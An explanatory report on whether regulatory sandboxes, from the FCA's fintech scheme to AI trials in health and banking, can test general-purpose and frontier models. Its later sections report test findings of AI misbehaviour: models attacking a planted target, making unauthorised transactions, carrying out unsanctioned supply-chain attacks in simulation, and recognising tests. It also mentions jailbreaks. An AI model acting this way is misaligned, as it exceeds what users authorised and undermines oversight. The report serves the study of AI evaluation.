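# Whether regulatory sandboxes can handle general-purpose and frontier AI models

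## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why are general-purpose models a hard case for it?

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a time-limited test of a new product under conditions agreed with the firm. The firm can try the product on real customers earlier, or with less legal uncertainty, than it otherwise could, and the regulator can study the product before it reaches a mass market. Financial regulators developed the idea for products such as payment apps and automated investment advice, and governments have since extended it to artificial intelligence (AI). General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Such a model has no fixed list of uses and may reach users in most of the world at once. It is an open question how much of a scheme designed for payment apps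 carries over to these models.

### Origin and spread

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, proposed the first regulatory sandbox in a November 2015 report to the Treasury, *Regulatory sandbox*. The report described a "safe space" where businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The FCA argued mainly on commercial grounds that regulatory uncertainty delays new products, deters investors and leads firms to abandon some ideas before testing them. The FCA's figures for the damage (about a third more time to reach the market, about 15% off a company's valuation) came from medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so they were at best a rough guide to finance.

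Applications opened in 2016. Sixty-nine firms applied to the first round and 24 met the criteria, according to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms on the second anniversary* (2016). Eighteen of those were ready to go ahead, including the banks HSBC and Lloyds and many start-ups. The FCA at first ran two rounds, or cohorts, a year. Since August 2021 it has taken applications all year round, according to McKee and Troullinou's *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (2022).

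Singapore, Australia and Bahrain quickly copied the scheme. Estimates of its spread since then vary with the date and with what is counted. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of jurisdictions with a sandbox at over 70 by the early 2020s, while the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* gives 199 sandboxes in 92 countries. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen cites a 2023 count of about 100 schemes by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and describes how sandboxes spread from finance to self-driving vehicles and the practice of law. Britain and Norway have run sandboxes on AI and privacy law, and the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one. Allen complains that adoption ran well ahead of the evidence, since the few independent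 studies measure what participating firms gained and provide almost no information about consumers or the quality of regulation.

### One trial, from application to exit

Bud, a British start-up in the first cohort, had an app that showed a user's financial products on one dashboard and a marketplace that introduced the user to other services. Most public information about its trial comes from Bud, which benefited from the scheme and had reason to praise it, but the sequence of events fits the FCA's description of the process.

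The trial began with an application, in which the FCA asked whether the product belonged to financial services, was new and would benefit consumers, and whether the firm needed a sandbox to test it and had prepared adequately. In Finextra's *Inside the FCA Sandbox*, a member of Bud's team recalls building the application around the idea, a hypothesis about the problem it would solve, and the firm's readiness to start. After accepting Bud, the FCA gave it a case officer. Bud still needed a licence because its test involved activities that only authorised firms may carry out. The FCA issued a restricted licence in late December 2016, four months after acceptance.

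Every trial follows a sandbox plan, which the FCA calls a testing plan, that sets the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* asks for a timeline with milestones, measures of success, limits on duration and on customers or transactions, customer safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. It suggests that tests last three to six months and have a strict cap on size, with enough customers to yield statistically useful data. Bud's trial was capped at 1,000 users, according to BBVA's *I participated in a 'regulatory sandbox'*, which reports a talk by Jamie Campbell, one of Bud's directors. An outside company also checked that the technology was secure and the data protected.

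Firms were supervised mostly through conversation. When Bud got stuck, its case officer pointed it in the right direction and left it to find the solution. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018), based on interviews with several firms, reports similar experiences among other participants. One firm whose case officer left midway considered the loss of continuity a major difficulty. The interviews also show that firms were largely free to choose their own performance indicators and usually chose commercial ones, such as how many customers adopted the product. A good result was therefore better evidence of demand than of safety, which depended on the safeguards around the test.

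At the end the firm writes a final report and, if it wants to carry on, applies to have the restrictions on its licence lifted. Bud went from 1,000 users to full authorisation this way. (Under the AI Act the regulator writes its own exit report on what was done and learned.) Deloitte's interviewees found this stage the least clear, and a few had submitted their final report without ever getting a clear exit date. Because some trials end early, the FCA makes every firm plan how to close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan in the first year because it attracted too few customers.

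The FCA received 146 applications over the first two cohorts and accepted 50, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), and 41 of those firms began testing. The timings in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* add up to between nine and ten months from application to the end of an ordinary test, not counting any wait for a licence.

### Guidance, enforcement relief and waivers

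A firm that carries out a regulated activity needs authorisation inside the FCA's sandbox just as it would outside, according to *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator's page for applicants. The sandbox is therefore not the exemption from the rules that people often take it to be. On top of this requirement, a sandbox can offer firms three legally different forms of help.

When the FCA gives guidance, it leaves its rules unchanged and explains what they mean for the firm. The weakest form is the informal steer, which the firm relies on at its own risk because the FCA may later change its view. Individual guidance gives the firm more assurance, because it sets out how the FCA would interpret its rules in the particular test, and a firm that follows it can expect the FCA to take no action against it.

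Enforcement relief is a regulator's promise not to fine or otherwise sanction a participant for breaches during the trial. The FCA offers it through a "no enforcement action" letter, which it uses only where guidance and waivers are unavailable. The letter lasts only as long as the test and covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action. It does not limit the firm's liability to consumers, which would be a separate measure called liability relief. The two are not entirely separate in practice, since the FCA warned in 2015 that letters and guidance might hamper some civil claims for damages.

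A waiver suspends or modifies a rule for a named participant, making lawful what would otherwise be a breach. The FCA can grant one only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and only if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive national or international law.

In the first year, the FCA used the restricted licence that Bud received more often than any of these. This licence scales the entry requirements to the size of the test but keeps the firm under supervision. Allen describes the basic premise of a sandbox as fewer rules and less risk of enforcement, which fits waivers and letters better than it fits the restricted licence that most of the early start-ups relied on.

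### Regulatory and technical sandboxes

Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment where software can run without affecting the systems around it. The two senses have overlapped from the start. The FCA's 2015 report proposed both a regulatory sandbox and a "virtual sandbox", where firms would test products on shared data without entering the real market. The FCA now runs a Digital Sandbox of roughly this kind for early-stage products. No customer can lose money in such a test, but the firm learns less about how customers behave with a real product.

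Buscemi and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. They define a technical sandbox as a place to experiment with an AI product and measure properties such as accuracy, bias and robustness. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority interprets the law and supervises the trial. The two can be combined. Buscemi and colleagues expect some participants to want only legal guidance and others to need testing as well, for which the regulator may have to bring in technical experts. Even a thorough test of a model is not a regulatory sandbox unless a regulator supervises it under agreed conditions.

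### Models, systems and systemic risk

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. An AI system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a diagnostic tool. It is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of a system, and turning it into a system requires adding at least an interface, and usually instructions, data and filters too. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems.

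When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, the model already powered a conversation tutor in the language app Duolingo, a tool in the app Be My Eyes that describes photographs to blind people, a system that helped Morgan Stanley's financial advisers search the bank's research, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT. These four systems had different users and could fail in different ways, but they all relied on one model, which none of the three outside companies had trained.

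A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and its maker is a frontier developer. The AI Act does not use the term, but its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk is similar. Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights, that arises from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. Since capability is hard to measure directly, the Act as adopted in 2024 uses the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate models below the threshold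 or change the threshold.

### Four assumptions of the classic trial

Bud's trial was manageable because the product had a known use, few people were exposed to it, any harm would have been small and could have been remedied, and the whole test took place in one territory under one regulator's authority. The FCA wrote some of these conditions into its standards, and others followed from its being a national financial regulator.

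A sandbox plan starts with a known use because the rest of the plan depends on it. In trials of automated investment advice, the FCA usually had qualified advisers check what the algorithm recommended. That safeguard makes sense when everyone knows the output will be investment advice. The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee only some of its uses. Customers find others after release, and a check designed for one use may be useless for the next.

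The FCA caps the number of people exposed to a test and expects the firm to recruit them, so that the firm knows who is taking part and can explain the terms to them. A model's developer can also cap the number of testers, but those testers may use the model to write to, advise or deceive people who never joined. A small group will also find only some of the uses that millions of people would.

The assumption about harm is clearest in the trial of a firm that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital to cover the loans it might have to make. The worst case was a sum of money that someone could estimate in advance. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds, and ordinary customers kept their access to the Financial Ombudsman Service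 and the national compensation scheme. Much of the harm that a general-purpose model can do is similarly modest, such as a wrong answer about a bill. Systemic risk is different because a refund cannot undo an epidemic, and it is hard to say how much capital would cover one.

Even in finance, the assumption of one regulator and one territory was only roughly true. The FCA had to consult a second British regulator about the banks and insurers they supervised jointly, and it could not waive many requirements because they came from EU law, which then applied in Britain. Still, it could license Bud, watch the test and close it down. The products built on GPT-4 in 2023 already touched education, disability services and investment advice, which each have their own authorities, and data protection law applies to all of them. Other countries have their own authorities for the same fields, and one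 regulator's promise of leniency does not bind the others.

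## What have sandboxes learned from products built on general-purpose models?

Sandboxes in Norway, Hong Kong and the UK have admitted products built on general-purpose models. Most participants were organisations, such as a university, a bank or a medical software company, that applied someone else's model to their own work, and each trial examined one use. The trials have produced useful evidence about how these products go wrong and which safeguards help, but much less about the models themselves. The fullest results come from British health care, where one participant measured its product's errors in real consultations and another tested what happens when the underlying model changes.

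### An office assistant at a Norwegian university

In November 2023, Microsoft launched Copilot, an AI assistant for its office programs that combined OpenAI's language models with the customer's own data. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) was interested but recognised that such a tool would by its nature collect personal information from the university's internal systems. It therefore ran a pilot with the sandbox of Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) describes that sandbox as an experiment that began in 2020, centres on European data protection law and takes four projects a year.

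NTNU's *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) collects the experiences of a small group of testers who used Copilot for a limited period, and makes no claim to be scientific. NTNU called the findings a snapshot because Microsoft was still changing the tool. The eight conclusions summarised in DataEthics.eu's *Norwegian Report* include advice for buyers that Copilot helps people who already understand the task but can be a challenge for those who don't, and that a public body needs an exit strategy from Microsoft.

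The regulator's own report followed in November 2024. Datatilsynet (2024) examined what happens when an organisation switches on Copilot, and warned that it might have to adjust its conclusions as the technology and the law developed. The trial concerned data protection in one workplace, and neither the university nor the regulator set out to test what OpenAI's models could do.

### Banks, and Spain's high-risk systems

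The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, runs a sandbox solely for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The first cohort included 15 uses, chosen from more than 40 proposals, and involved 10 banks and four technology partners, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *HSBC, StanChart, Alibaba Cloud Among First Cohort of HKMA’s Gen AI Sandbox* (2024). The trials ran from early 2025 to 31 October (HKMA, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, 2025).

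The headline results measure time saved. The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* reports that banks prepared suspicious transaction reports 30% to 80% faster, cut the processing of some documents from a day to about five minutes, and spent 60% less time on risk assessments. As in the FCA's early trials, these are commercial measures, and without error rates they provide little information about safety.

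In its report on the first cohort, HKMA (2025) concluded that the banks had identified and verified several practical ways to reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to present false statements as fact. HKMA (2025) also shared lessons on guardrails and fine-tuning at the closing symposium. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so banks in Hong Kong adapted the model itself, but they did so for banking tasks and judged the result by how well it did those tasks.

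A second, larger cohort has 27 use cases, chosen from over 60 proposals, and involves 20 banks and 14 technology partners. HKMA (2025) sees this as a shift from experimenting with what AI can do to deploying it securely and reliably. The cohort's trials were due to start in early 2026, according to AASTOCKS's *HKMA Announces 2nd Cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox*.

In the UK, the FCA runs a Supercharged Sandbox for early-stage AI products and AI Live Testing for market-ready ones. It planned two cohorts of AI Live Testing with about five to ten firms each, and started work with the first in October 2025 (FCA, 2025). Participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the uses included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. Advai, a technical partner, helps the FCA guide the firms. The second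 cohort includes Barclays, Lloyds and UBS and runs from April to the end of 2026. The FCA expects to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026), so it is too early to say what the programme has found.

AI Live Testing could be valuable because it takes place in the real market with real customers, but it may reveal little about general-purpose models because not every participant needs one. Retail Banker International reports that the second round drew proposals for small language models and for neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned patterns with explicit rules. Other proposals involved agents, which carry out tasks such as payments with some independence.

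Spain's sandbox is even harder to interpret on this point. It opened in April 2025 to twelve systems from Spanish companies, all classed as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment and credit scoring. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reports that the companies received training and advice, and that the authorities drew guidelines from the work. The 16 guidelines are non-binding and explain how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Eleven systems had completed the sandbox when it closed on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

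Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act Regulatory Sandbox* describes the 2023 legislation as open to general-purpose systems and the models beneath them. But AESIA identifies the participants by their legal risk class, so it is unclear whether any of their systems used a general-purpose model. The Spanish sandbox's main product is its guidelines, which help providers of finished systems with their own obligations.

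### Clinical notes and the limits of simulated tests

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI that counts as a medical device. The pilot, from April 2024 to March 2025, attracted 40 applications. The agency accepted five products and four finished, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. One was Automedica's SmartGuideline, a tool for supporting clinical decisions. MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) presents it as an attempt to overcome regulators' concerns about language models. The tool gives the model passages retrieved from a verified body of medical knowledge.

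The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and selected seven products from 51 applications. Participants had about six months of active work, and the programme's technical experts thought six to twelve months of testing would have been more suitable. The MHRA helped shape the questions and advised on methods, but the participants ran the tests and analysed the data themselves. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) contains the participants' own accounts.

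TORTUS AI, one of the seven, makes software that transcribes medical consultations and uses a language model to write the clinical notes. A clinician must review each note before it enters the patient's record. The company certified its product as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, on the basis that it only supports documentation. The trial examined whether the model's mistakes could extend the product's role from documentation to clinical decisions.

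TORTUS tested two safeguards. The Shell compares a draft note with the transcript and any text the clinician has added, and removes or rewrites whatever those sources do not support. The Context Guardrail screens the clinician's added text for instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The company switched each safeguard on and off in simulated and real consultations. In the real consultations, it ran the test versions alongside the normal product, so the experiment did not change the notes clinicians received.

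To score a note, the company's software split it into short passages and flagged those that the source material didn't support. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then classified each flagged passage by whether it could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or some other clinical decision. A note was out of scope if at least one flagged passage could. With both safeguards off, 39% of the real notes were out of scope. The figure was 20% with both on and 17% with the Shell alone, so the Shell accounted for the improvement.

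In simulation, the Context Guardrail reduced the rate from 56% to 42% without the Shell's help, but on real notes it had no significant effect. TORTUS had planted unusual instructions in every simulated consultation, and real clinicians seldom write such instructions. The guardrail may still be useful against deliberate misuse, but the simulated test alone would have overstated its everyday value. The MHRA drew the same lesson, and its expert committee warned that manufacturers may prepare for conditions that rarely arise and miss the variety of real use.

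A note could count toward the 39% without endangering a patient. One passage flagged in the trial was advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given. Measured by passage, the out-of-scope share was 2.9% without the safeguards and just over 1% with them. TORTUS used an AI judge, GPT-5.2, rather than clinicians for the ratings, partly because time was short.

TORTUS argued that such errors take its product into the territory of a higher device class. The MHRA accepted that a model's behaviour alone can take a product outside its stated purpose, but left open when this should change the product's legal status. In another trial, this boundary seemed to depend even more on use. The online health company Numan entered Nu, an AI coach that gives lifestyle advice to people on a weight-loss programme. Participants in an MHRA workshop were comfortable treating general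 advice on diet or exercise as wellness support. They were more inclined to consider the coach a medical device once it explained a person's own blood results, so a company could cross that line without changing the model.

### When the maker changes the model

A company that builds on someone else's model depends on the maker to decide when to update or retire a version. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, examined this problem with Safe Summarisation, a tool that condenses the notes from a patient's hospital stay. A language model picks out quotations from the notes and then writes a four-part summary. A clinician accepts the summary or has it edited or rewritten.

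NHS England drew up a predetermined change control plan for the tool. Such a plan lists the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device, the evidence each change requires, and the conditions for stopping or reversing it. The aim is to avoid a fresh regulatory assessment for every update. One listed change was a new underlying model, and NHS England tried it by replacing one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with another, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

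Each version summarised two weeks of synthetic clinical notes, and an AI judge scored the summaries. NHS England compared the scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values are likely to come from the same distribution and can therefore detect a change in spread as well as in the average. The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable, although NHS England had expected no measure to get significantly worse. Staff looked at examples and found that the newer model tended to include more information and pack it together.

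The test detected the change of model, which was its main purpose. It is less certain whether the summaries improved, because NHS England had not calibrated the judge, and the completeness scores varied widely when it ran the same notes through the system 500 times. NHS England also did not try moving to another maker's model, which it considered riskier than staying with the same maker.

A gradual failure may be harder to notice than a new version. NHS England added an invented disease to the second half of a four-week set of notes to see whether the scores would fall. They didn't, because the model could infer much from the surrounding text and the judge had no more information about the disease than the model did. The completeness scores fell only after staff removed the symptoms and other context. NHS England concluded that it would be better to monitor the incoming notes for anything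 unexpected and collect quick feedback from users.

Participants also told the MHRA that a third party's model can change what a product does in ways that are hard to trace to a single event, but British rules on monitoring devices after sale are based on the assumption that changes in performance are discrete and detectable. The MHRA recommended guidance on change control plans and asked manufacturers to treat a product's stated purpose as binding throughout its life. Draft regulations published around the end of the programme would recognise change control plans in law, but only for devices that an outside approved body assesses, which excludes Class I devices. TORTUS's product is in Class I, and NHS England intends to put Safe Summarisation there too, so the two trials with the most detailed evidence on language models concern products that could not use the new route.

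In Norway, a later change to Microsoft's software led NTNU to withdraw Copilot Chat from its staff from 19 March 2026. According to NTNU's *Copilot*, the university needed time for new privacy and security assessments before it could roll out the functionality. The withdrawal came less than sixteen months after Datatilsynet published its exit report on 26 November 2024. Copilot Chat is not the product that NTNU took into the sandbox, but the episode shows that an exit report can settle little about a supplier's later products.

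### What participants knew about the model

NHS England's preparation for the model swap illustrates what information a customer has about a model. It compared the two Claude models on matters such as training method, suitability for independent tasks, and how much text each could process at once. It flagged that the newer model refused fewer requests and might therefore quote passages about overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out. But the comparison has no entry for Anthropic's training data, and on the models' size and internal design, NHS England could record only that it expected no material difference for this task. These general descriptions suggested which problems to look for, but NHS England had to check the outputs to find out whether they occurred.

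NTNU was a step further from the models' developer, since it dealt with Microsoft, which got the models from OpenAI. European law requires an organisation to assess the effects on privacy before it processes personal data in risky ways. Microsoft (2025) offers public bodies a partly completed assessment for Copilot with baseline information, and tells them to adapt it to their specific use. This fairly describes the customer's legal duty, but the customer starts from the supplier's description of a product it cannot inspect.

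Outside readers cannot use the TORTUS trial's result to compare models, because the main text of the company's report names the model that judged the notes but not the one that wrote them. Even if the report named both, the 39% would describe a combination of model, transcription, instructions and note templates, as used by particular clinicians. NHS England found that changing the instructions alone can affect the output. With the same model, summaries became more complete when it was told to write as a senior consultant, and more readable when it was told to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training.

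Testing the whole combination is a strength if the aim is to protect patients or bank customers, because the combination is what they encounter. TORTUS's trial could show that one safeguard worked in practice and another did not, which no general test of the model would have revealed. But the result does not carry over to the next product built on the same model. A trial of note-taking also cannot show whether that model could help someone plan a cyberattack, since nobody in a clinic would ask it to.

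### Whether any finding reached the maker

The AI Airlock had no obvious route for its findings to reach the developers of the underlying models. The MHRA addressed its 31 recommendations to itself, device manufacturers, approved bodies and, in one case, all stakeholders. None was addressed specifically to the developers of general-purpose models, although participants had identified changes in those models as a problem. The developers can read the published reports, but the programme does not require them to respond.

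Model makers were closer to the trials elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud, which develops its own general-purpose models, took part in Hong Kong's first cohort and could have learned directly from the banks' experience. NTNU named Microsoft as one of its partners in the Norwegian project but stressed that the findings were its own. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, attended the closing event of Spain's sandbox. Findings could have reached someone able to act on them through any of these contacts, but the contacts do not show that a maker changed a model as a result.

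Large customers may have a better chance of getting a supplier's attention. In the Netherlands, the justice ministry's office for managing strategic suppliers and SURF, the IT cooperative for education and research, have assessed Copilot's effects on privacy more than once, outside any sandbox. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, written by Microsoft employee Kimmijser, reported in May 2026 that public bodies could still deploy Copilot after the latest reassessment. This is the supplier's account, but the Dutch buyers did reassess the product after it had changed, whereas a sandbox trial normally ends with its exit report.

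## Can a trial be bounded when a model's uses are open-ended?

A regulator can limit a trial of a general-purpose model, but the limits that make the trial manageable also make it less like the full release. The health and banking trials each kept to particular uses, and regulators learned little from them about the underlying model. A regulator that wanted to test the model itself could instead limit who gets access, how much they use it, what the model can do, or which version the trial covers. Developers released frontier models under some of these limits in 2026, mostly on terms they set themselves.

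### Limits on use

A trial that permits only one use of a model is the closest to those the FCA ran. The regulator can choose measures and safeguards to suit that use, but the model's other uses stay untested. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers will struggle to foresee those other uses, because frontier models may make new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity possible, and because most lawmakers and regulators are generalists with little time for the subject.

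Running many trials, each limited to one use, would help only a little. Ten trials would give good evidence about ten products, but firms volunteer the uses they are proud of, which are unlikely to be the ones that cause trouble after release.

A limit on use is also hard to enforce where harmful and harmless work look alike. Security staff search software for flaws to repair, and attackers search for the same flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes how a user can build a harmful workflow out of steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions, accounts and products. A supervisor who checked each request against the permitted use might see nothing wrong.

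### Limits on access

The developer can instead choose who may use the model. Two restricted releases in 2026 drew real boundaries of this kind.

On 7 April, Anthropic gave large technology and cybersecurity firms a preview version of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is good at finding security flaws because it is good at software in general. But the partners received it for defensive security work, so the scheme limited use as well as access.

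Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic held back a general release because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

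OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a wider public but restricted part of what the model could do. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released the general version on 3 September but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers ("only a handful of partners", Fortune, 2026). It planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

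The restriction greatly affected what users could get. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show an attacker could use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests in its ordinary configuration and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

The developers set the terms in both cases. Anthropic chose its partners, and OpenAI applied its own framework to its own model. Both companies had commercial interests in the outcome. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens Anthropic's public warnings and withheld access to OpenAI's promotion of an early model, GPT-2, in 2019.

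It is harder to establish what regulators saw. Anthropic expanded Glasswing after several weeks of collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government, but it does not describe agreeing a plan with a regulator or reporting to one. OpenAI's account of its preparations for Astra does not mention a regulator. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), lists the US government among the first testers, although using a model is different from supervising a trial of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra and reported on 28 September that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks compromise one piece of software to reach everyone who depends on it. AISI evaluates models but has no power to license or fine their makers.

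The US government did impose limits that summer, though by order rather than through an agreed trial. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while trusted organisations used Mythos, the same model without the safeguards. The government restricted Fable 5 within days because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A government can evidently control access to a frontier model after release, but nobody had agreed in advance what this restriction was meant to test.

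A release to selected partners is good evidence of what a model can do in capable hands but poor evidence of how the public would use it, because the partners passed security checks and had every reason to use the model as intended. If Astra's first testers were working with looser safeguards than the ordinary ones, they also could not show how well the ordinary ones would hold. Access limits may fail too. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that some outsiders found a way to reach Mythos Preview during the restricted period.

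### Limits on volume

A cap on the number of conversations limits the total harm a trial can do, but it also limits the chance of seeing a rare failure. Suppose each conversation independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful failure. The chance that *n* conversations all avoid one is 0.999999ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

| Conversations in the trial | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
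|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | about 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | about 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | practically certain | 1,000 |

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations would miss it 99 times out of 100, and the full release would then produce about 1,000 cases for every billion conversations. A trial would need about three million conversations to be fairly sure of finding the failure, and would cause it three times on average. Bud, a start-up in the FCA's first cohort, had a cap of 1,000 users. Each of them would have needed to hold more than 16 conversations a day to reach three million in six months.

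A trial with no failures does not rule out many failures in wider use. If 10,000 conversations pass without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about three in 10,000. This estimate uses the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of conversations tested. A model at that upper limit would fail about 300,000 times in a billion conversations.

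The example also optimistically assumes that somebody notices every failure. If users and supervisors caught only one in ten, the trial would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The example also assumes that the trial's users behave like the public. If a failure arises only in a language or line of work not represented among them, no number of conversations will reveal it.

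The FCA's early trials had the same statistical weakness, but a payment firm would have handled far fewer transactions, so a one-in-a-million error would have happened less often, and a refund would usually have fixed it. If a model gave out working advice on attacking a hospital's network a thousand times, the harm would be much harder to remedy.

### Adversarial testing and the missing rate

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers deliberately create the situations in which a model is most likely to fail. They can find in a few hundred attempts failures that ordinary users would run into once in millions of uses. This is the best reply to the arithmetic above, and developers rely on it heavily. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, counting only the time spent running the model under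 attack. The searchers could read the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then introduced measures against them.

One of OpenAI's tests illustrates the method. The company took the hardest problems from a benchmark in which a model must break into a target, and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment. A model attempting the task honestly would leave the second target alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did.

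Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, as OpenAI states. The failure rate in ordinary use is how often the risky situation arises multiplied by how often the model fails when it does. Adversarial testing estimates only the second number. If a model fails half the time in a situation that comes up once in 500,000 conversations, the overall rate is one in a million. If the situation comes up once in 5,000 conversations, the model will fail 100 times as often, but the adversarial test result would still be 50%.

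Even a comparison between two models can depend on which situations testers choose. Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test with the planted prize, but worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks. These findings are compatible because the tests involved different opportunities to misbehave. A regulator who had only one of them would have got the wrong impression of which model was safer.

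A developer can estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use before releasing it by replaying real tasks. OpenAI took past requests that its staff had made to Codex, its coding tool, and had the new model carry them out in simulation. It compared GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 tasks. GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags (0.083%) for misconduct at the third level of severity or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. Neither model had a flag at the fourth level.

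This comes closer to what a regulator needs, but by the rule of three, finding no fourth-level flags in 50,319 tasks is still compatible with a true rate as high as one in 17,000. OpenAI also warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of its customers, so it treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use. The simulation was also imperfect, because GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 4.76% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed those runs, the improvement over the older model stayed about the same.

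Regulators could learn more from a sandbox that combines adversarial testing with a replay of realistic tasks than from 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. They would still be unable to estimate reliably how often the most serious failures occur.

### Limits on capability

A trial can also restrict what the model is able to do, for example by withholding internet access, the power to run code or the ability to send messages and make payments. This removes whole classes of harm, because a model that can only return text to one person cannot empty a bank account by itself. (Whether the barriers hold is a separate problem, since some tests in 2026 reached outside systems.)

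Withholding tools from a model to limit harm during a trial also removes evidence about that harm. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with email, browsers and sales software, where ambiguous instructions created opportunities for mistakes. When the models were not told when to ask for the user's approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the tests designed to provoke them and Astra in 6.8%. With that instruction, the figures were 7.4% and 4.3%. A trial that withheld the payment tools would have recorded no such transactions.

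A trial that restricts a model remains informative if the released product keeps the restriction. A chatbot tested and sold without internet access should behave much as it did in the test. A general-purpose model is harder to test this way because, after release, other companies connect it to tools of their choosing, which is much of the reason they buy it.

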